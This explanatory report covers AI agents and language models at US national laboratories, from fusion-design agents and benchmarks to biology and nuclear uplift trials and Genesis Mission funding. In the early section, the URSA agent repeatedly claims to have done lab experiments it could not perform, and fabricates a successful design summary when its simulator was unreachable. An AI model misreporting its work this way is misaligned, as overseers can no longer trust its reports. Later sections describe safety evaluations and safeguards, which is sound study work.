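The comparison favours URSA because the researchers gave it the text of a published paper on this type of capsule, while Bayesian optimisation started with no knowledge of fusion. The result is therefore stronger evidence that using existing knowledge helps than that a language model is better at searching. The researchers also ran URSA only three times. The version of Helios they used treats the capsule as perfectly symmetrical, so it cannot simulate the uneven collapse that spoils many real experiments.

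Grosskopf and colleagues also published some of URSA's failures. In one, they asked it to find alloys that stay tough at very low temperatures. URSA, which had no laboratory, planned to make and test metal samples, then reported that it had done so and that the welds had succeeded. The researchers told it repeatedly that it could not perform physical experiments, but it kept planning them and claiming to have carried them out.

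In another case, the connection to Helios was broken. The execution agent noted that it could not run the program, then wrote a summary with an invented best design and a plausible graph of steady improvement. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the study had succeeded. URSA also once dealt with an error in its own code by installing an older version of a widely used software package, which later caused other problems.

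A scientist can prevent the worst of this by keeping a record of which programs actually ran, separate from anything the language model writes. Grosskopf and colleagues recommended such records and expected them to become more important as models get better at producing convincing fabrications. The same precaution would make sense on Venado if URSA works with a language model there. In the published tests, URSA used several OpenAI models and searched the web, which it could not have done on a classified network, so those tests are not evidence about Venado.

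### How MADA runs and learns from simulations

Livermore's MADA, which Los Alamos and Sandia helped to develop, is a similar system. Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, used it to design the layers of a fusion capsule. It works like this:

1. A scientist describes the goal in plain English, and a planning agent divides it into tasks.
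2. A simulation agent edits the input files for MARBL, a program that calculates how the capsule implodes.
3. A job management agent sends the simulations to a supercomputer, watches them and restarts any that fail.
4. A tool called Professor trains a neural network on about 3,000 finished simulations. The network learns to predict the outcome of a new design in a tiny fraction of the time that MARBL needs.
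5. A design agent tries new thicknesses in this fast imitation of MARBL, looks at the resulting graphs and decides what to try next.

MADA learns in steps 4 and 5, but the language model does not change. It gets its information about the problem from the new neural network and the earlier results in the conversation.

The design agent varied five thicknesses and tested 20 designs in each round. A design succeeded if its fuel became hot and dense enough to cross a calculated threshold for ignition, beyond which fusion reactions heat the fuel faster than it cools. One design succeeded in the first round. The agent then concentrated on similar designs, and 15 of the next 20 succeeded. In the final round, all 20 did.

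The rise from 1 to 20 is less impressive than it looks, because the designs in the final round were almost identical. The radius of the central gas was between 550 and 575 micrometres in every one, and if one design works well, its close neighbours usually do too. Shachar and colleagues accepted that a conventional optimisation program would also have found a good capsule. They saw MADA's advantage as letting a scientist discuss the goal with it and change the goal along the way. They added that designing a real experiment would require further work, including calibration against measurements. They did not name the language models, describing them only as "frontier reasoning models".

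*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's o3 as the model used in two of its three tests of MADA. The simulations ran on Tuolumne, a supercomputer at Livermore, so these results do not come from Venado either.

In one test, a shock wave crossed an uneven boundary between metal and plastic, which makes small bumps grow into long jets. The same thing can ruin a fusion capsule. MADA had to shape the initial energy so that the boundary moved fast but stayed smooth. It scored each design by

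15 × (*x* − *x*₀)² + 4 ÷ (1 + |*v*|),

where *x* − *x*₀ is how far the middle of the boundary has bulged and *v* is the boundary's average speed. A low score is good, because it requires a small bulge and a high speed. MADA tried 40 designs in two rounds and reduced the score from 4.1 to 3.7, an improvement of about 10 per cent.

The search took about 40 minutes, nearly all of it simulation time. Menon and colleagues estimated that an expert would need days for a comparable study, because the expert would have to set up each run, monitor it and extract the results. The estimate is believable, but they did not time an expert doing the work. An expert who had already written a program for these steps could have finished about as quickly as MADA.

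A different test compared MADA with conventional optimisation on a simulated problem in which a copper plate hit a copper target at 2 kilometres a second. The design was four numbers that set the shape of the target's far surface. When the goal was to make the jet as small as possible, MADA found the best known answer in all five attempts, with fewer than 40 trials each. This was an easy problem for anyone who knows some physics, since the answer is a flat surface.

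When the goal was the largest possible jet, MADA always settled on the same zigzag shape, with a score of 277. The agent wrongly called this "the global champion"; some of the 100 conventional searches found a better shape. Its explanation of why zigzags produce large jets was sensible.

In the third and much larger test, MADA managed 1,800 simulations of a heavy fluid mixing with a lighter one, with ten quantities to vary. After the first 200, it picked the two best designs and proposed swapping some of their features to find out which ones caused the good results. A human scientist might well do the same, and this is a better example of planning than the search for a flat surface.

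Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) called MADA's language model "specially trained", but Shachar and colleagues wrote that they had done no additional training, and Menon and colleagues used o3, a commercial model. Livermore may have been referring to a later version or loosely describing the tools around the model. The sample settings in the Department of Energy's *MADA Setup Reference Card v2* (2026) include OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so users could by then connect MADA to a much newer model than o3.

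### The 2026 test of fusion knowledge

The most rigorous public evidence comes from Los Alamos and Nvidia. For *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about inertial confinement fusion and put each one to 22 models three times. Two fusion researchers checked every question and its answer. Almost none were multiple choice, so the models could gain little by guessing. The models had no access to the internet or to a library of papers.

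Three language models graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. For a numerical question, 55 per cent of the marks were for the value and the rest for the method, units and assumptions. If two of the three graders found a critical error, such as a wrong equation or wrong units, the answer could get no more than 40 per cent, even if the final number was right. These are the scores of the four best models, out of 100:

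| Model | Overall | Numerical | Qualitative | Derivations | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Inkling Small | 65.9 | 53.7 | 64.4 | 74.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 55.3 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 58.3 | 48.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 64.9 |

Calculations were the hardest type of question for every model. The graders found critical errors in 58 to 71 per cent of the numerical answers, depending on the model, although some of these would be slips in units that an expert would notice quickly.

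GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra were both graders and models being tested, so they may have favoured their own answers. This probably made little difference to the ranking, because all three graders ranked the same three models highest, in the same order. Radha and colleagues also checked 30 of the grades themselves and agreed with all of them. That is a small sample, though, and on a separate question they found that one grader had given full marks to an answer with a critical error.

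By the time the study came out, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered more capable models than those in the table, so the scores are a poor guide to the best AI could do in late 2026. They are more useful as a warning that a model can know a subject well and still get the numbers wrong.

One of the questions shows how this happens. When a light fluid pushes a heavier one, any ripple on the boundary between them grows. The problem gave a ripple 1 micrometre high and 100 micrometres long, and asked how high it would be after 1 nanosecond and after 3.3. While a ripple is small, its height is

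*η* = *η*₀ cosh(*γt*), with *γ* = √(*Agk*),

where *η*₀ is the starting height, *t* the time, *A* a measure of the difference in density, *g* the acceleration and *k* is 2π divided by the length of the ripple. For the values in the question, *γ* is about 1.6 per nanosecond. The height after 1 nanosecond is then 2.6 micrometres, which is correct.

After 3.3 nanoseconds, the formula gives a ripple height of about 100 micrometres. But the formula stops being valid once the height reaches roughly a tenth of the ripple's length, at about 1.9 nanoseconds. From then on, the ripple grows at a nearly constant speed. One of the methods that Radha and colleagues accept gives a final height of about 33 micrometres, a third of the formula's result.

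None of the four best models calculated the later height correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small warned that the simple formula no longer applied. Nemotron Ultra used it for both times without a warning, and GPT-5.4 did the same with a purely exponential formula. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got the right answer only after the researchers rewrote the question to say that the growth changes from one type to the other.

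Radha and colleagues also tested two ways of improving a model. They further trained a model with 49 billion weights on 1.3 million scientific documents and about a million worked questions, and named the result Prospero. Its score rose by 10.7 points to about 40, still far below the leading models' scores, and it did worse than the original model on 53 of the 250 questions.

The alternative was to let a model look things up. Gemma 4, a small model from Google, scored 48.5 with papers that URSA had found, up from 34.7 without them. GPT-5.4 gained less than a point, which could easily be chance. Its training had apparently covered most of what was in the papers already, so supplying them did not correct its mistakes. Radha and colleagues advised laboratories to test existing models before paying for special training, though they expected such training to help with information that is not public.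 That would include much of the weapons laboratories' own data.

### Daily use and junior scientists

Staff at Los Alamos use the models for more than one-off trials. At the AI Jam, Barros said that he already used AI in some of his research, and Bent called it very important for "many of the tasks we do on a daily basis". Gary Grider told Vox that people quickly became dependent on the new tool, which suggests that use of the copy on Venado has also gone beyond trials. Los Alamos does not appear to have published figures on how often its staff use that copy or how carefully they check its answers.

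Some dependence on the models is harmless, since scientists also depend on simulation programs. It becomes a problem if people lose the ability to notice when a tool is wrong. Experienced researchers developed that ability before the models existed, but junior scientists have to do so while using them.

The models are good at many of the tasks that junior scientists usually learn from, such as writing a simulation program, working through a derivation or summarising the literature. About half of the participants at Argonne compared o1-preview to a PhD student or postdoc. At Los Alamos, it produced a practical model of how large systems fail, a type of task that had stumped previous students. Giving such work to an AI model gets a supervisor the result sooner but deprives a student of practice. This matters particularly at the weapons laboratories, which can no longer test their scientists'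 judgement against a nuclear explosion.

AI may also help people learn. Barros called the models "a great way to learn quickly" when he moves into a new area. The researcher who tried o1-preview on fusion thought that checking its reasoning could improve an expert's own reasoning, much as supervising graduate students does. None of these studies tested whether using AI helps or hinders junior scientists' learning, and checking mainly benefits someone who can already recognise a mistake. An experienced physicist would see at once that the formula for small ripples cannot apply to a ripple as high as it is long, but a newcomer might accept the answer of 100 micrometres.

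## Testing whether the models help people make biological or nuclear weapons

A model that helps a scientist plan an experiment could also help somebody plan an attack. OpenAI and Los Alamos began studying this danger in July 2024, six months before the agreement that put a model on Venado. Researchers have since found that models greatly improve novices' answers to written biology questions, but they have not clearly shown that models help novices do the laboratory work. Much less is known about whether models help people make nuclear weapons, because nobody appears to have published the results of using secret data to test an OpenAI model.

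Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model's help. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group a model and the internet, and another group only the internet. They need the second group because much of biology is already online, so a model can answer every question correctly and still add almost nothing to what a determined person could find.

Uplift in knowledge also differs from uplift in bench skill, the ability to carry out a procedure by hand. Someone with perfect written instructions may still contaminate a sample, misjudge when cells are ready or set up a machine wrongly. Scientists mostly learn tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down, by working beside people who have it.

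### What the laboratories have that OpenAI lacks

To test whether a model helps people make weapons, an AI company can write exam questions and hire consultants, but it normally lacks a biology laboratory where untrained volunteers can work under supervision, a large staff of weapons experts with security clearances, and the secret data needed to check the model's answers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) wrote that the Department of Energy has "the unique data, leadership computing and workforce" for such tests. A White House order on AI had told the department's laboratories to help evaluate frontier models, including the models' abilities in biology.

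These advantages matter more for nuclear weapons than for biology. The biology study at Los Alamos used harmless materials and no secret data, and a nonprofit later ran a much larger study without a National Laboratory. But no private laboratory can check whether a model's answers about warhead design are correct, because that information is secret by law.

### From voice and video to typed questions

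OpenAI (2024) planned to test GPT-4o, its newest model at the time, which could process speech and images as well as text. A volunteer who didn't recognise a piece of equipment could point a camera at it and ask what to do. OpenAI wanted both experts and novices to attempt safe, standard procedures that stood in for more dangerous ones. Los Alamos mentioned only experts in its announcement, and the study it eventually published included only novices.

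The plan addressed a weakness in earlier tests. According to Los Alamos, those tests had found that GPT-4 gave people a "mild uplift" in finding information that could lead to biological threats, but they used only written tasks. OpenAI pointed out that describing a laboratory measurement is much easier than performing one correctly on real samples.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported that early volunteers found the voice and video distracting. Some said the model interrupted too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble positioning the camera. People generally ended up relying on text. The model also kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none, which the researchers called the "red-button" problem.

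For the final study, the researchers switched to o1 with typed questions and encouraged participants to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a long report. This seemed to solve the red-button problem, but some participants now complained that the answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed their work. The published results are therefore about a text model, and the effect of voice and vision, which OpenAI had presented as the main novelty of the experiment, remains largely unmeasured.

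### Ten people in a Los Alamos laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Everyone attempted the same routine procedure, which biology students commonly learn, using harmless bacteria over about three days. Each day's work depended on success the day before, and anyone who failed could try a second time.

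Nearly everyone completed the first day. Most of the failures came on the second, when only one of the four remaining people in the internet group succeeded, compared with three of the five with o1. Everyone who reached the third day completed it. The researchers then used a sensitive instrument to check whether the bacteria had made the intended product.

| Measure of success | With o1 | Internet only | One-sided *p* |
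|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Instrument confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.50 |

The *p* values in the last column are not from the paper, but readers can calculate them with Fisher's exact test. At the first attempt, four of the ten people succeeded. If o1 made no difference, each of the 210 possible sets of four people was equally likely to be the successful one. Exactly three of the four come from the o1 group in 50 of these sets, and all four do in another five. The chance of a result at least this favourable to o1 by luck alone is therefore 55 ÷ 210, or about 0.26.

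With groups this small, hardly any result would have been convincing. One group would have needed at least four more successes than the other, such as five against one, for *p* to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold. Even if o1 really raised the success rate from 20 to 60 per cent, a study of this size would reach that threshold only about one time in seven. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that their pilot had too few participants for a statistically significant result.

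The paper also reports the second attempts inconsistently. It says that one person in the internet group finished at the first attempt and "one additional participant" at the second, which makes two, but gives the total as three of five. The participant-by-participant results show two people finishing at the second attempt, so the total is probably right and the "one" wrong. This matters because a total of two would have made the internet group look worse than it was.

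The last row of the table gives the strictest count. Romero-Severson and colleagues had defined success as detecting the product, and one person in each group completed every step without making a detectable amount. By that definition, the two groups differed by one person.

The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. An expert might suggest how to word another question to o1, without giving away the next step, or offer brief guidance before a second attempt. This was sensible in a trial run, since the researchers wanted to see people attempt every stage. But a person working alone on a weapon would not have an expert to help, so the success rates in both groups are probably too high. The help may have made o1 look less useful by helping people in the internet group who would otherwise have failed, or more useful by improving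 the questions people asked it.

Five months before the paper appeared, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) presented the findings as showing "ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", for good or ill, and gave no numbers. In the paper, Romero-Severson and colleagues were less confident, calling the results only "consistent with" uplift, though the results are equally consistent with no uplift.

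The researchers argued that future studies should concentrate on how people use a model and where they go wrong, and that formal significance tests don't make sense for this work because people and circumstances vary too much. Through close observation, they did notice that the model misled people most often about equipment, and they suggested that refusing to give specific instructions for operating laboratory machines might limit misuse. But variation between people is a reason to study larger groups rather than abandon statistics, and it's hard to explain how uplift occurred without being able to tell whether it did.

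### The trial with 153 novices

A much larger trial was already under way in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Most were undergraduates. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, the model on Venado. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous biology requests.

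Nobody coached the participants. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Scientists who did not know which group a person belonged to judged the results. Three of the tasks together modelled the making of a virus, though the virus in the trial was a harmless one that cannot reproduce by itself. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, published the success rates:

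| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues had registered the last row in advance as the trial's main result. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.76), and two more successes in the model group would have reversed it. The 95 per cent confidence interval puts the model group's success rate between about a quarter of the internet group's and 2.6 times as high, so the trial makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a substantial one.

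The best evidence of uplift came from growing human cells. People with models succeeded more often, and about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without (*p* = 0.025). This is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues compared several tasks in more than one way, so one such result could arise by chance. When everyone is included, *p* rises to 0.059.

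The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, the model group had a higher completion rate than the other group. After seeing the data, the researchers added a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that using a model improved results on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, but they may have given none.

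Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to models came to think that the models helped them less, while those without access came to think that models would have helped them more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video of a procedure may teach bench skills better than even accurate text.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build frontier models, helped pay for the trial. The companies benefit from a finding of little uplift, but the trial was registered in advance and judged blind, so it is hard to see how the money could have influenced the main result.

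### Why written tests give a different answer

The effect is much larger on written and computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that required written answers, computer code or a choice between several statements. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores.

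Both comparisons need care. A fourfold improvement can start from a very low level, as a rise from 5 to 21 per cent would. The experts had at most 30 minutes for each question, while some of the novices' tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Some novices also had experience in testing or prompting language models, which most people with no biology training would lack. Still, the effect is too large for these points to explain away.

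Laboratory work differs from these written problems, where a person can see exactly what to ask. At the bench, a novice must first notice that something looks wrong, then describe it well enough for the model to help, and then carry out a correct answer with careful hand movements. Even on written problems, novices don't get all the help the models could give, since Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

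A long procedure also fails if its hardest stage fails. Hong and colleagues found that participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. The model group ordered materials sooner than the internet group and ordered the correct ones about as often.

This can hide a real effect. Suppose a procedure has three stages, in which 60, 20 and 50 per cent of people succeed. If the stages are independent, 6 per cent of people complete all three (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5). A model that raises the success rate in the first stage to 75 per cent, but does not change the others, raises the overall rate only to 7.5 per cent. Researchers would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably.

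Tests on novices may also leave out the people whom models help most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find it, but few of their participants had much experience. OpenAI had planned in 2024 to test experts, but neither Hong's trial nor the Los Alamos pilot did so.

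### What has changed since mid-2025

The bench trials tested models that are now well behind the best. In its system card for o1, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI wrote that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. By September 2026, OpenAI had become more cautious. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places that model in the "High" category for biology and chemistry, which is for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat.

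OpenAI described this rating as a precaution and based it largely on four question-and-answer tests of laboratory problem-solving. GPT-6 Astra scored 56 per cent on questions about what had gone wrong in virus experiments, while virology experts had averaged 22 per cent. But it scored 41 per cent on questions about errors in commonly published procedures, below the 54 per cent that OpenAI took as the score of a strong expert.

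OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, but one of those passes depends on counting refusals as correct answers. The model answered 63 per cent of that test's questions correctly, short of the 80 per cent threshold, and its score rises to 90 per cent if every refusal counts as correct. Counting refusals this way is reasonable for a safety test because a model may be able to answer questions it refuses, but it makes 90 per cent an upper limit.

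OpenAI also referred to "previous wet-lab uplift studies", which test hands-on laboratory work, and wrote that more of them might change the rating. The rating could be too high, because Hong and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 gave novices little help in the lab, even though those models already did well on written tests. It could also be right, because newer models may be good enough at the stages where the older ones failed.

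No published laboratory trial appears to have used the models of late 2026. The AI company Reflection ran a small trial before releasing its Beam model, but participants did no laboratory work. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, and experts scored the plans. The trial compared Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, to test whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

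*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the nonprofit SecureBio, found mixed changes in the biological abilities of OpenAI's latest model and no "distinct step change". With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading a biosecurity check. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused such requests throughout.

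Novices' lack of bench skill could eventually matter less if machines in a real laboratory can follow a model's instructions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new test of how much laboratory work the model can carry out by itself in a simulation. However, a simulation leaves out many of the accidents that cause novices to fail, and somebody would still need access to the machines and materials.

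The age of the evidence is partly unavoidable. Romero-Severson and colleagues noted that a laboratory study can take months, so nobody can run one for every new model. They proposed running occasional large trials to find out exactly where models help, then quickly testing each new model on those points. This would be more useful than another set of general biology questions, because several existing sets no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

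### What OpenAI has tested on nuclear weapons

OpenAI tested o1 on nuclear questions. Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons held 42 conversations with a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and judged how much it might help somebody build a weapon. They rated 32 conversations as low risk and ten as medium. Four had first received a high rating, which other experts lowered on review. The public version of o1 refused all the requests that had led to medium or high ratings. o1 also answered 70 per cent of 87 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly.

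OpenAI (2024) concluded that the public version could not "meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. But OpenAI had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess some steps, and it wrote that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". This limitation is serious because testers without access to secret data might dismiss something true that a model had worked out about a secret design, or be alarmed by a confident answer that any weapons designer would know to be wrong.

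Neither OpenAI nor the Department of Energy appears to have published such an evaluation since. One may have taken place in secret, in which case much of the result would have to stay secret. The January 2025 agreement made such an evaluation easier, because weapons scientists can ask o3 about secret designs on Venado and compare its answers with real data. NNSA could still publish a general conclusion, such as whether o3 gave significant help beyond public sources, without revealing the questions.

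OpenAI's system card for o1 had a separate section on nuclear weapons, but the company's latest cards give them less prominence. Its formal ratings for GPT-6 Astra cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has headings for the same three areas and none for nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risks among those the company assesses, so it may still test for them without giving the results a separate heading.

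There is a reasonable case for putting biology first. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make and closely guarded, while many biological materials occur in nature and can be copied. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that such physical barriers and established security systems "substantially mitigate" the risks that AI adds to nuclear materials and facilities. The forum has an interest in that conclusion because it represents the companies that would have to do the testing, but it is right about the physical barriers.

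It applies best to terrorists. For a government that already has the material, or can make it, more of the remaining problems are in design and engineering, where a model might help. These subjects are also the hardest for outsiders to test. Experts told the Frontier Model Forum that progress was difficult without nuclear expertise and highly classified information, and the forum avoided the problem by concentrating on the security of facilities and materials. That leaves the government to assess whether models help with weapon design.

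### Anthropic's work with NNSA

Anthropic has said more than OpenAI about government testing of its models. It began working with NNSA in April 2024 to test whether its Claude models could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the work public that November. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said the government had "unique expertise" for evaluating some of these risks. The findings about Claude do not appear to be public.

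The partners later built a classifier that Anthropic could describe openly, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. It sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. It should flag a request for help with a weapon but not a student's question about how a reactor works. Anthropic used the classifier on real Claude conversations and planned to share the method with the Frontier Model Forum.

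NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial cases. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company generated hundreds of these from example questions supplied by NNSA. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the questions about weapons and raised no false alarms.

A few hundred cases are too few to show how often the classifier would raise false alarms in ordinary use, where almost every conversation is harmless. Suppose ten conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. In a million conversations, it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A test with a few hundred cases would probably not detect an error rate that low. Anthropic wrote that early results on real conversations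 suggested the classifier worked well, but gave no comparable figures for them.

The classifier also does not measure uplift, because it detects questions about weapons whether or not Claude could have given a useful answer. Anthropic's published work with NNSA therefore shows how a company and the weapons laboratories can cooperate despite secrecy, but it does not fill the gap that OpenAI identified in its own testing of o1.

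## How access widened under the Genesis Mission

The January 2025 agreement gave researchers at three weapons laboratories a model on one classified computer. In July 2026, as part of the federal Genesis Mission, OpenAI promised online access to its coding agent for about 2,000 researchers at National Laboratories and universities, cheap use of its models for others, and special tools for selected biologists and cybersecurity staff. OpenAI is one of many suppliers to the programme. The government's dispute with another supplier, Anthropic, put laboratory staff at risk of losing a model they already used.

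### An executive order without a budget

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Secretary of Energy to build one platform that connects the department's supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would train new models on the data, and AI agents would use the platform to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 research challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

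The order provides no money. The work is "subject to available appropriations", so Congress has to fund it. The programme's best-known goal, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from a Department of Energy press release rather than the order (McKenzie, 2025). Meeting it would take growth of about 7.2 per cent a year for ten years.

It is hard to say what would count as success. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the aim as doubling the country's research "output". That is easier than doubling productivity, which is output for a given amount of money or effort, because output can double if spending doubles. The secretary must report to the president every year on publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances", but AI can help people write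 more papers without improving the science.

Several large sums have appeared in announcements about the programme:

| Announced | Sum | Who provides it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2025 | $320 million | Department of Energy | First efforts, including the American Science Cloud |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Department of Energy | Grants to research teams |
| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Awards, data and research facilities |
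| July 2026 | More than $800 million | Companies and other partners | Computing, models, expertise and some direct funding |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 partners | AI tools and computing credits |

The first figure comes from Particle News, a news aggregator. The rows can't simply be added together, because the partners' July and October pledges probably overlap. They total $3.2 billion, but the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) puts the partners' tools and computing at $2.5 billion. Some of the federal money was also still to come. According to GovConWire, the Pentagon expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027, which had not yet begun.

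It is also uncertain how much of the federal money is new. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

The department received more than 5,000 grant submissions in six weeks and made its first awards to 278 projects, or about one for every 18 submissions. By October there were 297 projects at 369 institutions. The Department of Energy (2026) reported in July that the programme's consortium included all 17 National Laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies.

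The weapons laboratories also take part in the unclassified work. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory leads ten more, according to its *AI at LLNL*.

### What the December 2025 memorandum settled

OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy on 18 December 2025. Such a document usually records the parties' intentions and places few obligations on them. The two agreed to share information, coordinate their activities and discuss possible projects. OpenAI gave fusion energy as an example of where they might work together.

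The memorandum left the projects to "follow-on agreements", which would have to settle which model the laboratory gets, what data it may use, who pays and who owns the results. The January 2025 agreement was more definite, since it provided for a model on a named machine.

Deciding who owns an invention could become difficult. Suppose an OpenAI model proposes a new material, a laboratory's simulation program picks the best version, and a university makes it. OpenAI, the laboratory and the university could all claim to have contributed to the invention. In his order, Trump told the secretary to set clear policies on such cases, including "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments", and to write standard agreements on data use and model sharing.

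OpenAI had no special position among the signatories. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists memorandums with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon's cloud business, and with chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. The department said anything produced for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which seems to mean it should not depend on one company's technology. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called the 24 agreements "new research partnerships", but OpenAI and several others had worked with the laboratories for some time.

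### The six commitments of July 2026

OpenAI's offers became more concrete on 22 July 2026, the day of the first Genesis Mission summit. OpenAI made six commitments:

| Commitment | Who would get it | Stated value | What that comes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Codex | About 2,000 Genesis researchers at National Laboratories and universities | $4 million | $2,000 each |
| API support for two research campaigns | The campaign teams | $3 million | $1.5 million each, if divided equally |
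| Discounted API use | Participating researchers | Up to $10 million of use for $2.5 million | A 75 per cent discount |
| GPT-Rosalind, a model for bioscience | Selected laboratory researchers with eligible biology projects | None given | – |
| Early access to selected models and features | "Trusted" laboratory leaders | None given | – |
| Advanced cyber capabilities | Selected laboratory cybersecurity researchers | None given | – |

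Codex is an AI agent that writes, runs and corrects programs. OpenAI did not say what period the $2,000 for each researcher covers. It works out to about $167 a month over one year, or $56 a month over three. The money might run out quickly if a researcher leaves agents running for hours, or never if they only ask Codex for an occasional script.

The figure of 2,000 researchers is only 13 per cent of the 15,000 scientists in OpenAI's 2025 announcement, but it is more meaningful because these researchers are supposed to receive access. Even if none of them worked at universities, they would make up only 5 per cent of the laboratories' roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

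The API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's own software send requests to a model. Customers normally pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Under the discount, a team that spends $5,000 would get $20,000 worth of use. OpenAI does not say clearly whether the $10 million limit applies to all researchers together or to each of them, but a shared limit is far more likely given the size of the other commitments.

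If researchers used the whole discount, OpenAI would be giving away $7.5 million of API use. With the Codex access and the campaigns, the total would be $14.5 million. That is the value at OpenAI's prices, and its own cost is presumably lower.

The other three commitments are harder to value because they depend on whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI has good reason to be selective because models that help biologists and defenders could also help attackers. It can offer vetted users abilities that it restricts for the public. It did not publish its criteria or say how many people would qualify.

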